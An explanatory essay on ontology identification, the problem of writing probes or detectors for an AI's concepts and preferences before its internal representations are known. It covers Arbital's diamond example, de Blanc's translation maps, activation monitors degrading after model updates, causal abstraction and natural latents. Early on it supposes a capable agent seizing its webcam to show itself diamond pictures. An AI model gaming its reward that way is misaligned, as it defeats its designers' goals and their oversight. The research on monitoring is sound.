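# Writing a detector for an AI's preferences before its internal concepts are known

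## What does it mean to write a detector before the AI exists?

In AI safety research, a detector is a procedure that takes an AI's internal state and returns an answer about what the AI represents or wants. Google has already added simple detectors to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to the acknowledgments of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Engineers normally build a detector once they have a trained model to examine. Designers may need one earlier, either because it defines the goal they will give the AI or because they want to follow what the AI learns during training. This is much harder, because they must write a procedure for reading a system whose concepts nobody has seen yet. Most of the literature calls this problem "ontology identification", which means finding which parts of an unfamiliar model correspond to concepts people care about.

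The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started. Suppose programmers want an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal is precisely defined, because the amount of diamond can be measured by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Given a list of atoms and their bonds, a programmer could write the counting code in a few lines. But a learned model doesn't provide such a list. It consists of a great many numbers set by training, none of them labeled "carbon", so the programmer has nothing to run the code on.

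This example raises two difficulties, which Arbital calls "unknown substrate" and "unknown representation". The first is that the programmers may be wrong about what diamond is, since protons consist of quarks and quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered. The second is that even programmers who know exactly what diamond is may have no idea where it is represented in the AI's model of the world. Writing a detector in advance is mainly a problem of unknown representation, but the substrate problem also arises whenever an AI learns something about the world that its designers did not know. Arbital adds that if nobody can solve the problem for diamond, nobody is likely to solve it for the more complicated things that people value.

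### The parts of a trained model

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs improve. No one writes concepts into the network. While the network processes an input, such as a sentence or an image, it computes a list of intermediate numbers, called activations, at each stage, or layer. Most detectors read these activations.

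The commonest detector is a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers fit to the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, the researchers fit the w's and b on labeled examples, and a high score s indicates that the property is present. The probe is much smaller than the network. Its coefficients are meaningless without that network, because each one applies to a specific position in it.

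A world model is the part of an AI that predicts what will happen. It usually relies on latent variables, things the model infers but never observes directly, such as the temperature that produces many thermometer readings. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives simple examples in its toy models, each of which has a finite set of hidden states. At every time step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state with some probability, and that state produces an observation. The agent receives only the observations and has to infer the hidden states from them. For an AI with a camera, diamond is a latent variable inferred from pictures.

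An AI's representational framework, or framework for short, is the set of concepts it uses to model the world, together with the way it encodes them. Much of the literature says "ontology" instead, which can be confusing. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) points out that philosophers use the word for the study of the nature of reality, while computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality. Frameworks can differ in how they encode concepts or in which concepts they contain. For example, two AIs may share the concept of carbon but store it in different places, or one of them may have no concept of carbon at all.

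### AIXI-atomic

The consequences are easiest to follow in an agent with unlimited computing power, because its failures can't be blamed on a lack of intelligence. AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, treats every computable program that could be generating its observations and rewards as a hypothesis about the world. It gives simpler programs exponentially more initial weight and updates the weights as evidence comes in. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, a problem that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls "the big crux", but no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under the same starting weights.

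AIXI's reward is one of its inputs. To make it care about diamond instead, designers would have to look inside the programs that predict well and count the diamonds in them, and there is no general rule for doing this with an arbitrary program. Designers understand a program's output because it has to match the bits coming from the webcam, but everything between input and output is opaque to them. In an extreme case described on Arbital, a program might predict the webcam by simulating a universe in which a civilization evolves and tries to predict the bits, and any diamond count would then be somewhere in the thoughts of simulated people.

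Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds does not solve this problem, because a capable agent would seize the webcam and show it pictures. De Blanc rejects the same shortcut because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes its builders want in the world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has since given AIXI a general class of utility functions, which are rules that assign a number to each outcome. These functions go well beyond reward, but they apply to histories of what the agent did and observed, so finding a diamond inside a hypothesis is as hard as before.

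Arbital therefore tries a restricted agent, AIXI-atomic, whose designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Every hypothesis is now a simulated universe of classical atoms, written in the same format. Each atom is a record with an integer for its type (6 for carbon), followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The detector is one line that counts the type-6 records whose list holds exactly four type-6 records. On each turn the agent weights the simulated universes by how well they have predicted its observations, runs the detector on their possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected count. Arbital also grants that the simulations reproduce every phenomenon the designers knew of, and that the agent can get from a simulated universe to webcam data.

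The agent then runs in our universe, which is nuclear and quantum-mechanical, and none of its hypotheses represents such a universe directly. When quantum effects turn up in the data, the simplest atomic universe that fits them contains an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The counter still works on this hypothesis, so it counts the carbon in the imagined space around the computer, and the agent tries to make diamond there. Arbital gives no prediction of what the agent would actually do. Adding other kinds of universe to the hypothesis space changes nothing as long as the counter returns zero for them, because the agent then chooses its actions for their effects in the unlikely universes where carbon is fundamental.

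When the framework changes, the counter reports no error. It keeps returning numbers of the right type, but they no longer measure diamond. A hard-coded detector that crashed instead would be much less dangerous.

According to Arbital, trouble would probably come well before the AI discovers new physics. A realistic AI would not have enough computing power to model everything atom by atom. It would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it might at any time find a more efficient way to store what it knows about diamonds. That change in storage format would break the type-6 counter as completely as a switch to quantum mechanics would.

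A new framework can also raise questions that the detector's authors never had to answer. Once the AI knows about neutrons, someone has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon-12, counts toward diamond. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much people should care about it. Dividing a familiar category into parts exposes borderline cases, and deciding them is partly a matter of values. The AI could ask its programmers, but it would first have to identify them within its own framework, which is the same kind of problem as identifying diamond.

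### What designers can write early

"Writing a detector in advance" can mean three different activities. One is writing a fixed readout, such as the type-6 counter, which is finished code that refers to a definite place and format in the AI. According to De Blanc, programmers who assign values to states by hand must be able to understand the framework those states belong to. They typically can if they designed the framework, but they may not if the AI learned it. A fixed readout is therefore realistic only where designers can restrict the space of models in advance.

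Designers can instead write a search procedure that they run on the finished AI to find a concept from its description. Arbital's sketch for carbon looks for things that are made of six smaller things of one kind, near six of another and six of a third, and that bind to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern. The designers don't need to know in advance that diamond will turn out to be category 823,034, and they can run the search again when the representation changes. They still need to understand the format well enough to guess what carbon would look like in it, and the search has to pick out the right thing every time.

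A training procedure leaves more to be settled later. Designers prepare the examples, the labels and the form of the detector before the AI exists, then fit the detector's coefficients to the finished AI. Today's probes are made this way. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) implements a fixed policy on hacking for one target model and needs that model's activations. A probe that users could redirect to a new behavior without retraining is still a goal for future work.

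In the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, Soares and Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute observe that labels attached to parts of the AI's world model are brittle if the model's framework is liable to change. Labels attached to observations, such as photographs marked "diamond" or "no diamond", still apply after such a change, but using them requires learning which object in the world model each label refers to.

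A commenter on the Arbital page thinks the problem is "an artifact of the toy example". The commenter argues that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to specify a model of the world by hand, which nobody would do in a serious project. A system that learned from its perceptions what "programmer" means could, on this view, relearn the word the same way after a revolution in physics. This seems right as an argument against fixed readouts, and Arbital also concludes that designers should not hard-code. It is less convincing as a reason to stop worrying, because a learned link between words and the world is still somewhere inside the AI in an unknown form, and designers need a search or training procedure to check it. The commenter does grant that getting an agent to care about things in the real world seems to be a real problem.

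### Detectors that go out of date

A detector fitted after the AI exists can still fail if the AI keeps learning. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open language models to recognize four things, including harmful requests, personal data and refusals. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Compressing the weights to save memory lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 1 to 3 percent of cases. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, lowered it that much in 43 to 54 percent of cases and made roughly one probe in seven unusable. Probes for personal data degraded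 most and probes for refusals least.

Most of the information was still in the network but had moved. New probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same inputs through the old and new models, fits a map A that carries the new activations back to where the old ones were, and applies the old probe to the result. This fixed all 111 stale cases in the repair test. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes decayed faster in small models still in training, dropping to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A map of the same kind restored them in all nine cases. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reduces the damage beforehand by describing each activation in terms of its similarity to a set of reference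 inputs.

These repairs are encouraging for companies that update a model they already monitor. They help less with a detector written before training, because the map A requires an earlier version of the AI on which the probe worked, and none exists yet. The updates were also mild, since the models kept the same distinctions and only stored them differently. Replacing atoms with quantum fields in a model of the world would be a much larger change. For changes of that size, one option discussed on Arbital is for the programmers to inspect the AI's model again after each shift, which works only if they can read the updates fast enough.

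### The concept and the preference

So far the detector has had to determine whether the diamond is in the room according to the AI's model of the world. Designers may also want to know whether the AI wants it there. A preference is a ranking of outcomes that guides the AI's choices. An AI can be certain that a diamond is in the room and be indifferent to it, or be working to get rid of it, so designers can't infer the AI's preference from its belief that the diamond is there.

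Detecting a preference does depend on detecting concepts. Let U(x) be the value the AI places on a state x of its world model. Saying that the AI wants the diamond there means, roughly, that U is higher for states with the diamond than for otherwise similar states without it. Checking this requires a way to read U and a way to sort states by whether they contain the diamond, which is what a concept detector does. Pärnpuu reaches the same point from the AI's side, arguing that a system that models its environment has to express its goals in the model's categories, so the goals must change when the categories do.

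A detector that could read only U could show designers, for example, that the AI rates one plan far above another, but not why. An AI might give its highest rating to a plan that ends with a diamond in front of the webcam, whether it valued diamonds or pictures of diamonds. To find out which it values, designers have to find both concepts in the AI's framework and compare its ratings of states where only one of the two is present. They also have to distinguish the AI's wants from its beliefs, and finding the concepts does not solve that problem. The AI's own category may also match neither concept. If it values some class of hard, transparent objects that includes most diamonds and a good deal of glass, then the question "does it want the diamond there?" has only an approximate answer, however good the detector.

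## Can a program find a concept by its structure alone?

A search by structure needs less from people than any other procedure that designers could write before an AI exists, because it uses no labeled examples and no earlier version of the AI. Like the search for carbon, it identifies a thing only by what the thing is made of and how its parts are connected.

Such a search does not work on arbitrary programs, so Arbital suggests restricting the AI to models in a richer language. One example is a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what influences what from one moment to the next. A program could search such a network for the cause of a picture of a diamond, but that phrase has no clear meaning inside an arbitrary program. If the search returns several matches, Arbital suggests that the AI ask its programmers which one they meant instead of acting on a weighted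 mix of them all.

Pärnpuu credits de Blanc with first defining the problem of carrying a goal from an old framework to a new one. In 2011, de Blanc proposed a formula for doing this in small models, although Arbital later stated that nobody had even a candidate formula.

### De Blanc's translation map

Suppose an agent's designers defined its utility function U in its old framework O₀, and the agent now believes a new framework O₁. Each framework has a finite set of hidden states. For every action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The two frameworks share the same actions and observations but have different hidden states.

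De Blanc looks for a map φ from O₁ to O₀. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is the old utility averaged over that distribution, written U∘φ. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of the states. If the models are nearly identical apart from the names, φ should come close to matching their states one to one.

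To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map from O₀ back to O₁, here called ψ, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Start in a state of O₁, translate it into O₀ with φ, take action x there, and translate the result back with ψ. The outcome should agree with what O₁ itself predicts for x. Observations should agree as well, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and the same has to hold in the opposite direction. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

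D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ p(i) ln [p(i) / q(i)]

It is zero when q equals p, and it grows as q gives low probability to outcomes that are likely under p. The program looks for the φ and ψ that minimize the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

This version follows de Blanc's verbal description. The printed formula has an extra factor in each observation term, so the matrix dimensions don't match for multiplication.

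De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five cells. The search started from random maps and kept making small improvements, which led it to several different stopping points. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

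| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying them by this matrix gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent's goal is still the right end. If the goal had been old cell 2, the new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. That seems a sensible answer, although the designers never considered the question.

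The fit is worse in the middle of the corridor. In O₁, a step right from cell 3 always leads to cell 4. If the agent predicts this step by way of O₀, it gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end 0.50. This error adds −ln 0.36, or about 1.02, to the total. Translating cell 3 from O₁ to O₀ and back returns cell 3 with a probability of only 0.276. De Blanc's remark that this round trip nearly recovers the original information holds at the ends but not here. De Blanc also calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges that it is not practical for large models.

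### Two maps that fit equally well

The corridor is an easy case because its two ends look different. Suppose instead that a diamond lies in one of two identical closed boxes, L and R. The agent can wait or swap the contents of the boxes, and its camera shows two closed boxes whichever it does. The designers want the diamond in L, so U(L) = 1 and U(R) = 0. After an update, the AI stores the same two possibilities as states a and b. In both frameworks, waiting leaves the state unchanged, swapping exchanges the two states, and every state produces the same camera image.

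One map sends a to L and b to R, and another sends a to R and b to L. These are the only two maps with a total divergence of zero. The first gives a and b utilities of 1 and 0, and the second reverses them. If the program picks the wrong map, the agent will work to keep the diamond out of the box where its designers want it. Averaging the two maps would give both states a utility of 0.5 and leave the agent indifferent between them. The designers know which box they meant, but only by its label, which de Blanc's first requirement forbids the program to use.

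A small difference in the observations would break the tie. Suppose the camera catches a glint with probability 0.6 when the diamond is in L and 0.5 when it is in R. The correct map still scores zero, but the reversed one now scores about 0.08. This is small compared with the 1.02 that a single step from the middle of the corridor added to the score. If the framework had changed in other ways at the same time, errors elsewhere could outweigh this difference.

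De Blanc expects a good map to exist because both frameworks model the same reality, and so should resemble it and each other. But the philosopher W. V. Quine held that two theories can agree on every possible observation and still posit entirely different things. He argued similarly in *Word and Object* (1960) that two translators could write incompatible manuals for an unknown language, each fitting everything its speakers are disposed to say. If Quine is right, an AI's model could predict well without containing anything with the structure of carbon.

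### Maps that are too powerful

Giving the program more freedom in choosing a map makes it easier to find a match, but the match means less. For example, suppose another program checks four boxes for diamonds and keeps a running total of 0, 1, 1 and 2. A map can pair the four distinct states of a clock, in order, with those totals. Under this map the clock qualifies as counting the diamonds, but only because whoever wrote the map had already counted them.

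The pairing covers only one run of the program. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use a stricter test, called causal abstraction, which also covers what would have happened if something inside had been different. They begin with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows, for instance that it computes an intermediate value v. They run the network on two inputs, take the part of its internal state that supposedly holds v in the second run, and put it into the first run. If v is there, the network's output should change just as the algorithm's output would if its v were replaced in the same way. The share of swaps that give the predicted result is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

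Because v is seldom in a single neuron, researchers first convert the activations to new coordinates with an invertible function called an alignment map. They make the swap there and then convert back. They train the map until the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The map plays much the same role as de Blanc's φ.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then passes the test on any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

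- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer can produce every output for some setting of its activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.

These conditions are fairly mild. For transformers, the networks behind today's language models, the paper shows that the second condition almost surely holds before training, if the arithmetic is exact. The proof works, roughly, because activations that lose no information identify the input. A powerful enough map can therefore reproduce the algorithm's computation and choose activations that lead to the matching output. The network then passes the test because of computation done by the map.

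Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one experiment, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With linear maps, accuracy for two candidate algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the information had become hard to find there. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared. The most complex map scored over 80 percent even on an untrained network with random weights. Accuracy for one algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed near 50 percent with every map, apparently because the maps lacked the capacity to represent it.

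The other main experiment used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In an example of the task, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but the algorithm could be aligned with the smaller ones too. The alignment was 100 percent accurate even for randomly initialized models. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer alignment map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training.

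Researchers therefore face what the paper calls the "non-linear representation dilemma". If they allow only linear maps, they may miss information that the network stores non-linearly. If they allow any map, they learn nothing from the test, and there is no accepted principle for setting a limit between the two.

Two results suggest a partial solution. Linear maps followed the models' performance much more closely than nonlinear maps did, although they sometimes scored higher than the model. The learned nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can use limited data to learn one that works on new cases. A detector's score on cases unlike its training cases is therefore much better evidence than its score on familiar ones.

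### Are linear maps safe?

Researchers disagree about whether linear maps are enough for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do so. However, Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Neuroscientists often use linear maps to match brain recordings to computer models, but some find arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others find them too restrictive.

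The first group now has better evidence. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can find a variable that the network doesn't use. This can happen when inputs with and without some property differ along one direction in activation space, and moving along a second, unrelated direction changes the output. A linear map can combine the two directions, so that swapping in the property from another input changes the output, even though the network never connects the two directions in normal operation.

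To demonstrate this, the authors invented a rule under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. English has no such rule, so we would not expect a competent model of English to follow it. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they nevertheless found the rule in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

Sutter and colleagues' other main case tests a hypothesis that a researcher might actually believe. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 percent accuracy, and according to a hypothesis in a published benchmark, models like it use a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying that variable from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a map whose swaps mostly had this effect. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the map had found, the model still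 got 98.8 percent of its sums right, compared with 99.12 percent when they deleted two random dimensions. The model evidently did not need the variable. They call this strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

These checks would be useful for a detector. For a genuine feature, subject-verb number agreement, the inputs already lay in the region that produced the corresponding output, and the direction that separated them also steered the output. For the spurious features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that steered the output. But researchers can run such checks only once they have the network, and the checks rule out particular false matches without guaranteeing that a true one exists. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding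 interventions and still leave it unclear where in the network each variable is.

### Assumptions that make the answer unique

Designers therefore have to restrict what counts as a match before they search. One restriction that works is to look only for natural latents, which are hidden variables that make parts of the world independent of one another and can be recovered from each part alone. Other restrictions come from statistics, where researchers have long studied when data determine the hidden variables behind them.

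A statistical model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters give the same distribution of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so it is the same for μ = 1 and σ = 2 as for μ = 2 and σ = 4, and the two settings cannot be distinguished by any number of tosses.

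World models can have the same problem. Suppose two independent latent variables, s₁ and s₂, each with a standard normal distribution, produce everything a camera records. The combinations (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, so a model that uses them fits the data just as well. If s₁ were the size of a diamond and s₂ the brightness of a lamp, the AI might have two variables that each mix the diamond's size with the lamp's brightness, and no variable for the diamond's size alone.

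This ambiguity disappears if the data are a linear mixture of independent latent variables that are not normally distributed. A sum of such variables is generally closer to normal than its parts, so a program can recover the originals by looking for the least normal linear combinations of the data. This method, called independent component analysis (ICA), leaves only the order, scale and sign of the variables undetermined.

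For nonlinear mixtures, independence is not enough, as Darmois showed in 1952. Take the heights and weights of many people, and replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height:

z = P(weight < w | height = h)

At every height the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100, so z is independent of height. But one could also begin with weight, or with almost any mixture of the two, and construct an independent partner for it in the same way. The data can therefore be split into independent variables in infinitely many ways, only one of which gives the true latent variables.

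Any of several further assumptions makes the answer unique again, apart from minor ambiguities. One is that the data form a time series in which each latent variable depends on its own past. The variables must then be independent of one another across every time lag as well as at each moment, which leaves far less room for false solutions. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that this is enough if the dependence on the past is strong enough and the variables' distributions are far enough from normal. Another is that the variances of the latent variables change between known segments of the data. In the simplest models of that kind, only the squares of the variables can be recovered, so their signs are lost.

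*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) generalizes these results. It assumes that researchers also observe an extra variable u, and that the latent variables are independent once u is known. According to *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023), u has to take many distinct values, which can be hard to arrange. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) restricts the mixing process instead of using u. It assumes, roughly, that each latent variable influences its own limited set of observations. This recovers the variables up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each, but the assumption also has practical limits.

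All of these assumptions are about how the world produces data, so designers can't check them by looking at an AI. It would be surprising if everything people care about satisfied them. Even where they hold, they usually leave the order and sign of the variables undetermined. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) see no reasonable way to decide whether a model should represent an object's horizontal position from left to right or from right to left. This is the same ambiguity as with the two boxes. The sign hardly matters for position, but a preference detector with the wrong sign would report that the AI wants what it is trying to avoid. One or two labeled examples would settle the sign, but the program would then no longer be working from structure alone.

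### Do separately trained models agree?

Designers might not need to find the true variables. If every training run led to the same framework, they could study one AI and write the detector for the next. Nelson and colleagues distinguish this consistency between runs from recovery of the true variables, and prove an approximate version of consistency, the easier goal. For a broad class of models, including next-token predictors, two perfectly trained copies have nearly the same representations in their intermediate layers, up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift. The size of the remaining error depends on how much the later layers stretch or compress distances, which is hard to measure. Applying ICA to each copy then removes the rotation, leaving only the order and sign of the components undetermined. Matching the true variables requires a further assumption about how the data arise.

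An older theorem applies to the last layer of many classifiers and language models. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their representations use all the available dimensions, a linear function converts one model's last layer into the other's. This limits Quine's argument for these models, because their shared form fixes how the last layer produces the output.

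Real models never agree exactly, though, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that models with nearly identical predictions can still have very different representations. They constructed a series of model pairs whose predictions became steadily more alike, with the KL divergence falling from 0.8866 to 0.0001. Throughout the series, the representations scored only about 0.001 on a measure of how close they are to being linear transformations of each other, where 1 is perfect. This is possible because models can give some answers almost no probability, and rearranging those answers in the representation hardly affects the KL divergence, even if it changes the geometry completely.

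Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Two of them had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations had a similarity score of only 0.55. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. Two dimensions leave little room for ten categories, and in a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. Large models may therefore learn more similar representations than these two did.

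Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that two models have similar last layers if their logits, the raw scores from which they compute probabilities, are close. But the usual training loss corresponds to KL divergence, which compares the models' probabilities instead of their logits. A student model trained with this loss to imitate a teacher can therefore match the teacher's probabilities well and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. So a detector built for an old AI may not work on a new one, even if the new one predicts equally well.

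### Learning the concept from observations

The commenter on the Arbital page who called the problem an artifact of the toy example would avoid structural definitions. According to the commenter, all the serious proposals specify the AI's behavior directly in terms of what it perceives, and even a formal account of language learning would have to start from perceptions. On this view, what an AI had learned about a word such as "programmer" would survive a revolution in physics and even help the AI work out the new theory. Six months later, the commenter still thought this a serious concern and added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently. When pressed, people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had fallen back on a subtler justification for studying the problem, which the commenter had not seen published.

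The objection is correct that labeled observations supply information that structure lacks. If someone opened the left box once, showed the camera what was inside and said "left", the AI could tell the two maps apart from then on. Some of the identifiability theorems rely on similar help, since the extra variable u acts as a weak label. A system that keeps learning can also adjust to a new framework that nobody foresaw, whereas de Blanc's program can do this only for a small class of models.

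Labeled observations only rule out the concepts that disagree with them, so photographs cannot distinguish diamonds from anything else that makes the camera show one. Arbital describes a version of this approach in which the AI identifies diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. It warns that an AI able to model distant superintelligences might conclude that one of them was simulating it, and that the simulation was the most probable cause of its pictures. That superintelligence could then influence what the AI took a diamond to be. This possibility is remote, but a screen showing a diamond to the camera would raise the same question of which cause the AI should identify as the diamond.

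New physics also brings cases that no label covered, such as carbon-14. The alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues learned failed after a much smaller change, when only the names in the sentences were new. So designers would have to test a learned concept after a revolution in physics, which again requires a way to read that concept. They might train a reporter to read it, but the reporter would also have to learn from cases that people can label.

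## Which concepts should turn up in any framework?

Designers would need fewer labeled examples if they knew in advance that any AI that predicts the world well must have certain concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves something close to this for one class of concepts. Part of the motivation is how children learn to talk. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which are far too few to rule out all the other things the word could mean. The baby must therefore have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word, and other babies must have arrived at much the same candidates.

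### Natural latents

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They give the same probabilities to two observable parts of the environment, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

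The answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

Temperature comes close to satisfying this for the gas. The molecules in one region carry information about those in the other only because we can infer the temperature from them. If we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing more about one region by measuring the other.

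Redundancy means that each part is enough to determine Λ without the other:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature nearly satisfies this too, because even a small region contains enough molecules for us to calculate the temperature very precisely from that region alone. For approximate cases, Wentworth and Lorell require only that the conditional entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ) be at most some small number ε for each part. This entropy is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing Xᵢ. It is 0 if Xᵢ determines Λ and 1 if Λ is still as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

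A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂ and that both of their latent variables satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice's latent variable is a function of every latent variable Bob could use if and only if hers is natural.

To prove this, suppose Alice's latent variable is natural and we fix the value of Bob's. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both are Alice's latent variable. Two independent quantities can only always be equal if neither varies, so fixing Bob's value also fixes Alice's.

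For the other direction, suppose Alice has a guarantee that holds for every latent variable Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which satisfies mediation trivially because once X₁ is known, it has no remaining variation that could correlate with X₂. Alice's latent variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent variable must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two facts are the redundancy condition.

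The result is useful for a detector because Alice and Bob only need to agree about X₁ and X₂, which can be a small part of what each of them models. A chemist who believes in classical atoms and an AI that has discovered quantum fields may agree about how gases behave. If they do, the chemist's concept of temperature is a function of whatever the AI uses to explain the gas. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make sure their concepts carry over to theories nobody has thought of yet.

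### Two thousand coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare in practice, so it matters how quickly the guarantee weakens when a latent is only approximately natural. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result (the more common side), then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

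The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair. Carol can estimate the bias from 1,000 flips to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in either direction. About 6 percent of the possible biases are that close to one half, and for those the median is uncertain by about 1 bit. This suggests an average uncertainty of roughly 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

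The approximate version of the theorem adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error:

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound, since the first batch determines its own median exactly. However, the median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't satisfy mediation. A batch with 510 heads has the same median as one with 990, but anyone who saw 990 heads in the first batch would expect about as many in the second. A suitably rounded version of the bias comes much closer to satisfying both conditions.

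The same reasoning can settle some cases that de Blanc's program could not resolve. In the example of the two closed boxes, no observation revealed which one held the diamond, so its location was not redundant and the theorem does not apply. But suppose the camera again catches a glint with probability 0.6 if the diamond is in the left box and 0.5 if it is in the right one. If nobody swaps the contents and the glints are otherwise random, a batch of 1,000 pictures will indicate the wrong box less than once in a thousand times. The diamond's location is then very nearly a natural latent over two batches. The designers can also tell which state is which by computing the location from the pictures and comparing it with the AI's variable.

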